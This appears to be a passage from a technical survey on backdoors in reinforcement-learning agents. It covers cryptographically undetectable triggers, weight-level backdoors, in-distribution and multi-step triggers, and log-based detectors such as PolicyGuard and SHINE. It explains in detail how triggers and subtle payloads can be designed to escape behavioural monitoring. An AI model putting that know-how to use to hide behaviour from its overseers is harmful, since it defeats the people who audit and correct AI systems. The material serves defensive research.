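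Identification becomes possible in principle if the number of states has a known limit. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 developed test plans for *conformance testing*, which checks whether a black-box machine matches a known design. Their plans allow the machine to have more states than the design, up to a stated maximum. The plans must include every input sequence as long as the number of extra states, so their size grows exponentially with that number. In the warehouse, a robot that responds only to the latest move has one state and the lock has ten. Testing every sequence of ten moves shows whether the lock is there. If the robot might have twenty states, the tester needs to try every sequence of twenty moves, about 1.1 trillion in all.

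The tester must learn the maximum number of states from something other than the behaviour, such as the size of the robot's memory. That seldom helps, because a memory of only 64 bits has about 18 billion billion states. These test plans also assume a deterministic machine that the tester can reset and feed with chosen inputs. Someone who has only a log can't reset the machine or choose its inputs, and must work with the sequences that were recorded.

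### Triggers protected by cryptography

A determined tester could try every combination of ten moves. Goldwasser and colleagues replace the combination with a secret that no feasible search will find. Their simplest version divides the input into n groups of bits and activates the backdoor when the parities of the groups (whether each has an odd or even number of ones) match a secret pattern. The probability that a given input does this by accident is 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 20, the backdoor is about as hard to trigger by guessing as one that uses ten moves, and with n in the hundreds, guessing is infeasible. However, anyone who can read the network can copy the pattern from it.

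Their main version uses a *digital signature*. The holder of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message, anyone with the matching public key can check it, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The backdoored model reads its input as three parts: a message w, one bit y that names the desired output, and a block σ where a signature could go. It then computes

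output = the attacker's choice y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

output = the original model's output, otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker changes y and σ, a total of n + 1 bits for an n-bit signature. The construction requires only *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues also say exactly what "undetectable" means. Take a specified honest training procedure and a backdooring procedure, and let a tester examine a model from one or the other. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every tester that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

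| P(tester answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − P(tester answers "backdoored" for an honest one) |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial as the key gets longer. In the *black-box* version the tester can only query the model. In the *white-box* version the tester also has its full description. The signature backdoor meets the black-box standard. It does not meet the white-box one, since the signature check is in plain view.

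Someone who has seen many inputs that trigger this backdoor still cannot make a new one. An investigator with a recording of an activation could replay that input, but could not work out how to trigger the robot in a different scene.

### From classifiers to policies

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for classifiers and similar predictors, which give one output for each input. The black-box result also holds for policies, even though a policy acts many times and its actions affect its later inputs.

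A policy that chooses an action from its current observation is a classifier whose categories are actions. With four actions, two bits are enough to specify the one the attacker wants. Given the same random draws, the original and backdoored policies behave identically until an observation contains a valid signature. To steer the agent to a point where the policies differ, an investigator without the key would have to forge a signature, no matter how many steps they could feasibly run or simulate. An observer who has only a log of untriggered behaviour can do no better, because an investigator with query access could generate such logs at will.

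The attacker's main difficulty is getting the signature into the robot. A camera adds noise, and one wrong bit invalidates a signature, although Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes can make the trigger less sensitive to errors. A policy with memory could receive the signature a few bits at a time. If another robot conveyed two bits with each move, a 512-bit signature would take 256 moves, which is slow but may look like ordinary traffic.

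This protects a backdoor only while it is dormant. Once a valid signature arrives, the payload runs, and the proof does not make the resulting behaviour any harder to notice. A robot that drives into a closed aisle is equally conspicuous whether the trigger was a digital signature or a yellow patch.

### Backdoors hidden in the weights

In the white-box results, the backdoor stays hidden even from investigators who have far more than a log. Goldwasser and colleagues gave two constructions for networks with one hidden layer, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used at the start of training. In the main construction, the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who has one input with and without the pattern can find it by subtraction and copy it.

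*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses n inputs to m values. The attacker first picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws a matrix that maps z almost to zero. Adding z to an input therefore hardly changes the output. Even with every weight visible, the total variation distance between the backdoored and honest networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and a hundred values, that is around 0.01. This limit applies even to observers with unlimited computing power, whereas the earlier results held only for tests that are feasible to compute.

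The backdoor is also undetectable in policies with such a first layer. As long as nobody applies the secret vector, running the network cannot reveal a difference that is absent from its weights. However, the attacker gains only limited control, because the backdoor makes the network respond almost identically to two inputs that it should tell apart. An attacker could make a robot overlook a change but could not make it take a chosen action, such as turning left.

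Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that nobody else can feasibly find such pairs of inputs, but their proof requires the later layers to keep distinct values well apart. A policy that outputs four action scores can do this only if its first layer reduces the whole observation to four numbers or fewer, so for most policies only the undetectability result applies.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the output. The attacker takes an ordinary trained image classifier, adds a faint signal to some weights in its final layers, and covers the signal with random noise. Finding the signal is at least as hard as *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting a slight excess of variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few of many coordinates. Researchers believe no feasible method can solve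 this problem when the excess is small enough. On the standard image set CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the network. Across all the paper's tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The proof by Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored network with a copy of the clean one that has similar noise in its weights. It does not cover an investigator who has the original network. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which matters more for a policy than for a classifier. If an agent decides differently on 1.5% of steps, and the steps are independent, it will depart from the original policy at least once in 78% of hundred-step episodes. Someone reading the logs who knew the original policy well might notice. Choudhary and colleagues also assume that the classifier's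 top answer is usually well ahead of the second, so that noise seldom changes it. This assumption is doubtful for the many policies that choose between nearly equal actions.

### Guarantees for triggers outside the clean subspace

A defender can get guarantees of their own by assuming something about the trigger. Bharti and colleagues assume that it changes the observation in directions along which observations hardly vary in normal operation. Suppose a robot's speed and wheel rotation readings always rise and fall together, so that clean readings lie along a line when plotted. A trigger that raises only the speed reading moves the point off the line. Replacing each point with the nearest one on the line weakens the trigger, and removes it completely if it pushes at right angles to the line.

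With D measurements instead of two, the defender runs the agent in a trusted environment, finds the d directions in which its observations vary most, and calls the space they span the *safe subspace*. From then on, the agent sees only the part of each observation that lies in this subspace. Bharti and colleagues prove that, with enough clean data, the return lost under attack is at most

L / (1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

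Here L limits how sharply the policy can react to a change in its observation, γ is the discount on future rewards, and the λs are the variances in the directions the defender discards. The error ε comes from limited data and shrinks as the clean sample grows. The policy must also behave optimally when untriggered, and the triggered observations must not be too large on average.

The guarantee is weaker for long tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound is therefore useful only if L times the square root is below 0.01. It is tightest when the discarded directions never vary, as in one of Bharti and colleagues' tests, on the Atari game Boxing, where the trigger was a value in a byte of memory that is always zero in normal play.

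This defence makes a trigger harmless without finding out whether there is one, and it requires control over what the agent sees. The safe subspace can also be used to test a log of observations, by measuring how far each one lies from the subspace. Uddin and colleagues tried both the defence and the test in *ORAN-DEFEND*, using recorded mobile-network measurements. Each observation had 160 dimensions (eight readings over twenty time steps), and they estimated a 20-dimensional safe subspace from 2,048 clean observations. They planted backdoors with four published methods, TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. When they confined the trigger to directions outside the subspace, the defence restored all the lost return in every case, and the distance test had an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00.

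Vyas and colleagues' trigger, a missing tile in Breakout, breaks this assumption. Tiles often go missing in normal play, so an image with one more gap lies within the safe subspace, even though the game's mechanics make that particular gap practically impossible. Bharti and colleagues' method had erased a white square in the corner of the same game. Against the missing tile, more clean data did not improve the method's results, and changing the size of the subspace improved them very little.

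Uddin and colleagues measured this failure by letting the trigger alter the network readings directly. They computed the length of the part of the trigger outside the subspace as a share of its total length:

| Way of planting the backdoor | Share of the trigger outside the subspace | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
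| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Four cases are too few to establish the conclusion that this share alone predicts recovery. For the bottom three rows, the distance test's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62. Some triggered observations lay closer to the subspace than clean ones did.

Other methods could still detect the triggers. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal observations, recovered 94% to 100% of the lost return when trained only on clean data. A small classifier perfectly separated triggered from clean observations, but it was trained on labelled examples of both, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have.

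Clean reference data matter too. When a tenth of the data used to estimate the subspace contained triggers, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the defender treated the trigger's direction as normal. An owner who estimates normal behaviour from old logs runs the same risk if the backdoor was already being triggered when those logs were recorded.

### When an activation is detectable in principle

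Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study whether a defender can tell that a particular input is activating a backdoor, when the trigger can be an entirely ordinary input. An attacker chooses a clean yes-or-no function and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a backdoored function that differs from the clean one at the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

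The theorem requires the trigger to be drawn at random. If attackers could pick the trigger before choosing the clean function, they could make the two cases look exactly alike. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a real attacker who picks a yellow patch because it is convenient.

Whether a defender with unlimited computing time can detect a backdoor depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions the attacker must choose from, which both sides know. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best achievable chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times the VC dimension times ε, or one half if that is larger. The defender can therefore detect backdoors that are rare enough, and they must be rarer when the class is more flexible.

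The defender learns a function from a small random sample of recorded inputs and outputs, then uses it to predict the output for the suspect input. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the model's actual output. A small sample will usually miss the rare inputs where the backdoor acts, so the learned function tends to resemble the clean one. Christiano and colleagues give their defender the model's full description, but this method never uses it, so someone with a log of states and actions could apply it to a deterministic policy.

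Suppose the robot, backdoored or not, turns left exactly when every feature in some subset of the ten is present. The VC dimension of such rules is 10. If the backdoor changes the robot's decision in one situation out of 10,000, the constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof give the defender at least a 98% chance of winning, using about 1.8 million independent recorded steps. If the robot can follow any rule on the ten features, the VC dimension is 1,024, and the same proof guarantees nothing better than guessing. Real policies are much more flexible than either set of rules, and successive steps in a log are far from independent.

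Limited computing time makes backdoors harder to detect for some classes of function. Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, Christiano and colleagues prove that no defender with feasible computing time can win the game for Boolean circuits of moderate size, even with access to the full circuit. Their attacker starts with a circuit whose ordinary outputs look like random bits to anyone without the key, and flips one of them. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one hides its payload, because the flipped bit looks as random as the others. A robot's turns are far more predictable, so an attacker who wants to send it into a closed aisle cannot rely on this method to hide the payload.

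Some simpler functions, such as decision trees, are easy to defend. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no checks. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender need only count the checks that the suspect input passes through. An unusually long path suggests that someone has added a special case. Counting takes no more time than running the tree once, but the defender has to look inside the model, because a log of states and actions doesn't record the path.

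## Attack experiments: what different triggers and payloads leave in the log

The limits so far describe what the best possible observer could learn from a log. Attack experiments provide evidence of what backdoored agents leave in it. Researchers usually report how well the agent does its job without the trigger and how often it takes the attacker's action when the trigger is present. Neither figure measures how noticeable an activation is, which depends on whether the recorded states, actions or rewards look unusual. These rewards are the ones the agent earns in use. Many attackers also falsify rewards, but only in the training data, which the agent's user rarely sees.

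### Patches and fixed actions

Many attacks still follow the pattern of TrojDRL, in which a patch on an Atari screen makes the agent take one particular action. Later researchers mainly changed how the backdoor gets into the agent. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) tampered with only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps. Q-Incept, a 2025 attack that Guo and Huang later used to test PolicyGuard, keeps its falsified training rewards within the range the game can produce. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor called Daze through the simulator in which an agent trains, without seeing or changing the agent's rewards. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* introduced both TrojanentRL, which sits in a software component used for training, and InfrectroRL, the weight-editing method described earlier.

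All five have results for Breakout, where the agent moves a paddle to keep a ball in play:

| Backdoor | Where it enters | Normal score, relative to a clean agent | Attacker's action chosen when triggered | Score lost when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | Training data | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Q-Incept | Training data | 96% | 100% | not given |
| Daze | Simulator | 98% | 98% | not given |
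| TrojanentRL | Training software | 98% | 30% | 41% |
| InfrectroRL | Finished weights | 100% | 99.9% | 99% |

These figures come from three papers with different test conditions, so small differences between rows mean little. The Q-Incept row is from Rathbun and colleagues' own comparison.

An activation leaves similar traces however the backdoor was inserted. The screen recording contains a patch that the game never draws, and the agent tends to repeat one action. In Rathbun and colleagues' Breakout tests, the agent did nothing, so the paddle stood still while the ball fell. If a normal agent does nothing on a quarter of its steps, a CUSUM rule that allows one false alarm per 10,000 steps would raise an alarm after about seven steps with the patch on screen.

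BadRL is harder to detect from the agent's actions, because its attacker shows the trigger only when a wrong move would greatly reduce the return. In Breakout the trigger appeared in 0.47% of states, so each action's share of the whole game's total would shift by at most half a percentage point, but the score would still collapse. Across four games, Cui and colleagues put triggers in 0.5% to 4.9% of states and cut returns by 76% to 100%.

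With TrojanentRL, by contrast, the triggered agent in Space Invaders chose the attacker's action only 23% of the time but lost 78% of its score. An observer looking for one repeated action might miss a payload that mostly disrupts the agent.

Some published figures for TrojDRL, which both papers use as a baseline, are unreliable. Cui and colleagues report return losses of 3.13% in Breakout, 5.35% in Q*bert and 32.63% in Space Invaders, while *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* reports 53.13%, 75.35% and 72.63% for the same games. Only the leading digits differ, so at least one of the tables probably contains copying errors.

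Where the attacker inserts the backdoor affects whether an observer can find a clean agent for comparison. InfrectroRL alters a finished model, so the original may still be available. The altered agents kept only 85% of the clean score in Q*bert and 87% in Seaquest. Rathbun and colleagues point out that when the simulator is malicious, the victim has no clean training data to compare against.

Daze also works on agents with continuous controls. In three simulated control tasks, the payload set every control to −1, which made the body fall over or stop moving. The backdoored agents came close to this action 92% to 98% of the time when triggered, and their returns without the trigger were similar to those of clean agents. Rathbun and colleagues also tried the attack on real robots. One accelerated and almost never turned when the trigger was present.

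### Rare but ordinary situations

A trigger patch that the environment could never produce is itself evidence for anyone who records the screen. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) avoids leaving that evidence by using *in-distribution triggers*, which are patterns that the environment can produce anyway. Its main example is LavaWorld, a small grid that the agent has to cross without touching lava. The trigger was two lines of lava that met in a cross or a "T", and the payload was to step into the pattern. The agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 ordinary episodes and stepped into the pattern in 94 of 100 triggered ones.

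The recorded states would look normal, but the actions and the reward would not, because the agent walks into lava and earns nothing. Even if all three failures in ordinary episodes were steps into lava, the agent would be about 31 times as likely to step into lava with the trigger as without it.

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, built backdoors in four environments. The first was plain LavaWorld, where an unnatural trigger changed the numbers in the agent's observation. Backdoored agents reached the goal in 98% to 99% of ordinary episodes and entered lava in 98% of triggered ones.

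The second, Randomized LavaWorld, scatters ten lava squares at random, and the trigger is five of them forming a plus sign. The agents selected for analysis succeeded in essentially all ordinary episodes and passed 93% of triggered tests. Clean agents also passed 23% to 25% of triggered tests, probably because the scoring accepts normal behaviour from an agent that never saw the pattern, so the backdoor accounts for less than 93%.

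A trigger that can occur naturally may expose the backdoor during testing. If the outer ring of the 11-by-11 grid is wall, as is usual, the plus sign appears in about one in 2,400 random episodes. An owner who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 98% chance of generating it at least once, although the agent might not see it.

In the third environment, Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object from two. The trigger is a particular colouring of the walls, and the payload is to choose the wrong object. The selected agents scored 100% both with and without the trigger. One version of the trigger uses nine wall squares with six possible colours each, so a given pattern appears by chance about once in 10 million episodes. A million test episodes would have a 9% chance of including it. Another version uses three squares, and its pattern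 appears about once in 216 episodes.

Real agents recognise triggers less exactly than in these counts. Ashcraft and colleagues found that backdoored agents often chose the wrong object when the walls only resembled the trigger, though extra training reduced these misfires. An agent that responded to the nine-square trigger with up to two squares the wrong colour would misfire about once in 10,700 episodes, compared with once in 10 million for an agent that required an exact match.

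The scores for Randomized LavaWorld and Colorful Memory cover only agents whose backdoor worked. In a wider set of Randomized LavaWorld runs, 99 of 741 backdoored agents reached 95% success on the triggered task. Only 84% of them reached 95% on the ordinary task, compared with all 496 clean agents. But an attacker can also discard failed agents before releasing a model, so an observer is more likely to encounter an agent whose backdoor works.

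### Triggers spread over several steps

In the fourth environment, a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, a three-wheeled robot has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks move at random. The trigger is two blocks that keep fixed positions relative to the robot as it moves, and the payload is to drive to the red circle. Backdoored robots reached the green circle in 98% of ordinary episodes and the red one in 98% of triggered episodes. Clean robots reached the red circle in 3% to 4% of triggered episodes. Almost every training run in this environment succeeded, so selecting the successful runs does not explain the result.

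A single snapshot with two blocks near the robot is unremarkable, but Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge that the whole sequence would almost certainly be abnormal. Their robot's policy used one snapshot at a time, so an observer who compared successive snapshots could find a clue that the policy did not use.

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor in an agent that scheduled jobs in a simulated cloud-computing system. The trigger was a sequence of observations that met a set of conditions. Accuracy without the trigger averaged 97.8%, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. The attacker could also set how long the payload lasted. A detector that checked each decision against only the latest observation could miss both the trigger and its connection to the payload.

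### Triggers made of an opponent's moves

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, trained agents for simulated contests between two walking bodies, some humanoid and some like four-legged ants. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a while, and the payload was to lose as quickly as possible. They wrote the backdoor as an explicit rule, then trained a recurrent network to imitate it.

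Wang and colleagues call the trigger indiscernible to the human eye, but they report no test with viewers. The attack worked better when the opponent paused for longer. In the ants' race to a finish line, the backdoored agent won 41% of matches after a five-step pause and 5% after a hundred-step pause. An opponent's pause should normally help the agent, so it is suspicious when the agent does worse.

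The table gives the backdoored agent's results against both kinds of opponent. Its last column applies the finer CUSUM formulas from earlier to these results, with one false alarm per 10,000 matches:

| Contest | Win / tie / loss without the trigger | Win / tie / loss with the trigger | Triggered matches before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 50 / 5 / 45% | 24 / 2 / 74% | about 40 |
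| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47 / 1 / 52% | 10 / 69 / 21% | about 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 50 / 0 / 50% | 17 / 0 / 83% | about 30 |
| Sumo | 28 / 42 / 30% | 11 / 55 / 34% | about 70 |

Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raised the failure rate by 4% to 33%, but their results for the humanoid race contradict this. Losses in that race fell from 52% to 21%, because most triggered matches ended in ties. An observer who counted only losses would have thought the agent had improved. In Sumo, ties are common even without the trigger, so results alone are weak evidence, and the recorded movements would probably be more useful.

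*Plan2Cleanse* uses backdoors of the same kind and treats whether the backdoor has been triggered as part of the state. An ordinary log doesn't record this, so an observer has to infer it from the opponent's earlier moves.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies agents that practise against a downloaded opponent. The opponent makes only legal moves, but the agent learns a backdoor from playing against it. Any opponent can then trigger the backdoor by doing nothing for four steps, and the payload is that the agent also does nothing for four steps.

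*Fox in the Henhouse* highlights its strongest results, a peak success rate of over 90% and an 80% fall in returns, with 3% of the training data corrupted. Across twelve combinations of game, training method and network, the trigger worked 31% to 91% of the time. Returns fell by more than 80% in three of the twelve, and only when trigger moves made up 30% of the game. When they made up 5%, returns fell by 7% to 35%.

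An opponent that stands idle for almost a third of a game is easy to notice, but the log looks much more ordinary when there are fewer triggers. In the game Surround, one backdoored agent paused for four steps at a rate of 0.7% against normal opponents, and Liu and colleagues found that its mix of actions was close to a normal agent's. After the trigger, which was a pause by its opponent, it paused 83% of the time. If 0.7% is the chance of a pause at any given moment, a pause straight after the opponent's is about 119 times as likely with the backdoor as without it. Two such pauses would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but only to someone who knew to look for them.

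Some of Liu and colleagues' results show traces of the backdoor even without the trigger, although they judge the attack stealthy partly because the victim's training looks plausible. In Pong, one type of agent averaged 18.9 points against a normal opponent after clean training, 15.3 after the 3% attack and 12.2 after a 5% attack. A user with no clean agent for comparison would probably think training had gone badly.

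### Ordinary triggers and ordinary payloads

Researchers often call an attack "stealthy" if its trigger is inconspicuous or the agent performs well without the trigger, but an inconspicuous trigger can set off a very conspicuous payload. Conversely, Yang and colleagues' grid agent responded to an artificial patch by walking to a different destination, which looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know where it was supposed to go.

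Ashcraft and Karra also trained a subtle payload in Pursuit, a game in which several agents have to surround a randomly moving target. They retrained one pursuer to get within one step of surrounding the target but not complete the capture. Each of its moves could look normal on its own, so the main clue is that the reward for a capture is repeatedly missing. They describe no trigger pattern for this agent and don't report a score for its normal behaviour, so the experiment is evidence only about payloads.

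The table sorts the other studies by how ordinary the trigger and the payload would look in a log that records both:

| Trigger | Payload fails conspicuously | Payload looks like ordinary behaviour or an ordinary mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Does not occur in normal operation | Kiourti and colleagues; Cui and colleagues; Q-Incept; Rathbun and colleagues; *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*; Ashcraft and colleagues (LavaWorld) | Yang and colleagues |
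| Ordinary at each step, unusual as a sequence | Wang and colleagues; Ashcraft and colleagues (Safety Gymnasium) | Liu and colleagues; Yu, Liu and colleagues |
| A rare but ordinary situation | Ashcraft and Karra (LavaWorld); Ashcraft and colleagues (Randomized LavaWorld) | Ashcraft and colleagues (Colorful Memory) |

Some placements are debatable. A four-step pause is an ordinary mistake if it happens occasionally, but not if it takes up much of a game. The job scheduler's placement is tentative because how odd a bad schedule looks depends on the jobs.

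Most of the studies use conspicuous payloads, largely because researchers judge an attack by how much it reduces the agent's return. Rathbun and colleagues, for example, chose their payload for the simulated control tasks because it makes the agent fail. A real attacker may have a different goal, such as making a warehouse robot take a slightly longer route past a particular shelf.

Conspicuous payloads make behavioural detectors look better than they are. Each triggered action provides strong evidence, and a failure soon produces strange states, such as a robot lying on the floor. The detector may therefore be recognising damage too late to prevent it. In many of these tests, an owner could get a similar result by watching the agent's score. If the benign reference data contain few ordinary failures, a detector can also get a high AUROC by flagging every breakdown, even if it cannot distinguish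 a backdoor from an ordinary fault such as a broken wheel.

In Colorful Memory, the triggered agent walks down the corridor as usual but chooses the wrong object. If a clean agent makes that mistake 2% of the time, three triggered episodes are enough for a likelihood ratio above 10,000. At 20%, the observer needs six. Clean agents may well make mistakes often, since half of those in Ashcraft and colleagues' wider set of runs failed to reach 95% success.

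## Experiments with detectors that use only states and actions

A detector that sees only states and actions must learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. Guo and Huang built such a detector, PolicyGuard, and tested it on backdoored agents in seven games. Their experiments are the main evidence on whether an observer can detect when a backdoor activates from recorded behaviour. Other researchers had worked on similar detectors for several years, but they were looking for broken sensors, altered physics and unusual routes.

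### Anomaly detectors built for faults

*DEEDEE* (2025) lists the usual tests for anomaly detectors in reinforcement learning, none of which involves a backdoor. The tests include noisy, drifting or dead sensors, blurred screens, wind, and changes in gravity or in the agent's body. Some of the detectors also need more than a log of states and actions. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured how far each state lay from normal ones in the second-to-last layer of the policy network, which requires access to the network's internals.

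Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that most tests used noise that was independent from one step to the next, whereas a smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes errors that persist. Their detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics for each variable over the last ten states, such as its median, its number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these to an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a case as unusual if only a few splits isolate it. A version called DEXTER+C accumulates the scores with a CUSUM rule.

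In the new tests, noise was present from the start of each episode, and only its pattern over time changed partway through. When the observations were pure noise, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 for one pattern and 0.83 for another, and DEXTER+C raised the alarm after an average of 20 and 28 steps, respectively. PEDM, an earlier detector that predicts the next state and measures the error, scored 0.51 and 0.50 and never raised the alarm. PEDM did better on older tests with severe faults in CartPole, where it scored 0.90 to 1.00 and needed one to three steps to raise the alarm, while DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71 and needed at least 50.

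Neither design suits backdoors well. PEDM checks whether the environment responds to each action as expected. The environment still responds normally during a payload, so PEDM has little to detect until the agent reaches unfamiliar states. DEXTER reads only states, so it can detect a strange action only through its effects. Nasvytis and colleagues mention illusory attacks as a reason to look for patterns over time, but they tested neither those attacks nor backdoors.

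*OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing backdoor detection, because some of its anomalies were changes in the policy itself. The method trains a network to imitate the actions in normal trajectories, without using rewards, the agent or its environment. It then derives two features from the network: how far the agent's actions score below the network's highest-scoring actions, and whether the estimated value of the agent's state rises steadily as the agent nears its goal. An isolation forest fitted to normal trajectories flags unusual combinations of these features.

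The method did much worse when normal behaviour was more varied. Wang, Erfani and colleagues measured its performance with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 100% for a perfect detector. In a simulated moon landing, where every normal trajectory came from one agent with one goal, the method scored 99.8% at detecting landings by a worse agent. It scored 80.4% on artificial detours in taxi trips to three destinations in Chengdu, and 39.6% on detours by ships off Australia, which had many destinations and no roads to follow. It caught 64% of the ship detours, but only 29% of its alarms were correct, even though 9% of the voyages were anomalous.

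Wang, Erfani and colleagues also tuned every method for the best F1, which requires examples of the anomalies. Their experiments did not include backdoors, but an attacker who wants a warehouse robot to pass a particular shelf needs such a detour. A robot that visits a different shelf on every trip is more similar to the ships than to the moon lander.

### How PolicyGuard scores a step

In PolicyGuard, the defender first runs the agent in a clean environment and records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, and the final reward of each. One network converts each observation into a short vector. A recurrent network then processes these vectors and the actions in order, and produces a summary hₜ of the episode up to step t. PolicyGuard computes a summary of the whole episode from the last hₜ.

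A *Gaussian process* is fitted to predict the final reward from these summaries. It bases each prediction on similar cases it has already seen and gives a measure of its own uncertainty, the *posterior variance*. Similarity comes from a formula called the kernel:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2γ²)

The similarity between two summaries is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by γ. PolicyGuard uses the posterior variance as its anomaly score.

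Suppose the summary of each pass through the warehouse junction is a single number, γ is 1, and all n clean passes had the value 0. If the noise in the reward has a variance of 1, the posterior variance for a new pass at distance d from the clean ones is

1 − e^(−d²) × n / (n + 1)

| Distance from the clean passes | Variance after 9 clean passes | Variance after 99 clean passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
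| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Adding clean data makes familiar steps score as much safer but barely changes the scores of steps far from that data. This difference separates normal steps from strange ones.

Rewards influence how the network summarises an episode, but they do not appear in this formula. The score measures how unfamiliar a step is, not how badly it turns out, so a rare, harmless event can score as high as an activation, while a payload made of familiar actions in familiar situations scores low. For example, if the robot turned left on 10% of clean passes, another left turn will not stand out unless the yellow patch is visible in the observation.

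With up to four million recorded steps, the exact calculation would take far too long. PolicyGuard therefore replaces the data with a small set of representative *inducing points*. Guo and Huang give the number of these points as 600 in one place and 100 in another.

The Gaussian process compares whole episodes as well as steps, but a detector working at step t does not have the rest of the episode. PolicyGuard therefore builds *pseudo-trajectories*, each of which joins the real steps up to t to the later steps of a different recorded clean episode. It computes the variance at step t for each one and averages the middle half of the results, so a few bad joins cannot dominate the final score. In tests, 64 pseudo-trajectories were enough. The recurrent network processes steps only in forward order, so the added steps leave hₜ unchanged and affect only the summary of the whole episode.

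### Working backwards from lost episodes

PolicyGuard takes its Gaussian process from EDGE, a method for explaining which steps decided the outcome of an episode. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already used EDGE against backdoors, but only after an attack had done damage. It starts with complete episodes from an environment where the attacker is active, including some that the agent lost. EDGE picks out the steps that mattered most in each loss. SHINE then hides as many features of the states at those steps as it can while the agent still chooses roughly the same actions. The features that remain are the suspected trigger.

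EDGE needs only states, actions and total rewards, but hiding features requires query access because the agent must be given altered states. This access lets SHINE identify the trigger, while PolicyGuard can only raise an alarm. In Pong, Yuan and colleagues recovered the trigger patch with an F1 of 0.998 from 1,000 episodes, 100 of which the agent had lost. With 200 episodes, including 20 losses, F1 was still 0.978. They also retrained the agents to ignore the recovered triggers. In the game You Shall Not Pass, this raised the agent's win rate in the poisoned environment from 18% to 48%, about what it had been without the trigger.

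SHINE works only if the payload greatly reduces the agent's reward. Yuan and colleagues regard any other attack as unsuccessful and hardly worth defending against. But a backdoored robot that takes a slightly longer route past a chosen shelf still completes its deliveries, so EDGE has no failure to explain. The triggers in Yuan and colleagues' experiments were also common, with a 10% chance of one at every step even in the setting they describe as very infrequent.

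### Results in seven games

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games with TrojDRL's patch triggers and on the four walking-body contests from *BACKDOORL*, where the opponent's movements are the trigger. For comparison they adapted SHINE and several methods that examine how a policy responds to chosen inputs:

- Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that makes a network choose a particular output. B3D does the same with queries alone.
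- STRIP blends the input with other images, and SCALE-UP brightens it. Both then check whether the decision stays the same.
- *PolicyCleanse* searches for opponent's moves that make the agent's reward collapse.

They ran every attack in two forms, one trained into the policy in the usual way and one hard-coded. The table gives the average AUROC for each:

| Method | Patch, trained | Opponent, trained | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent, hard-coded |
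|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| Neural Cleanse (B3D if hard-coded) | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
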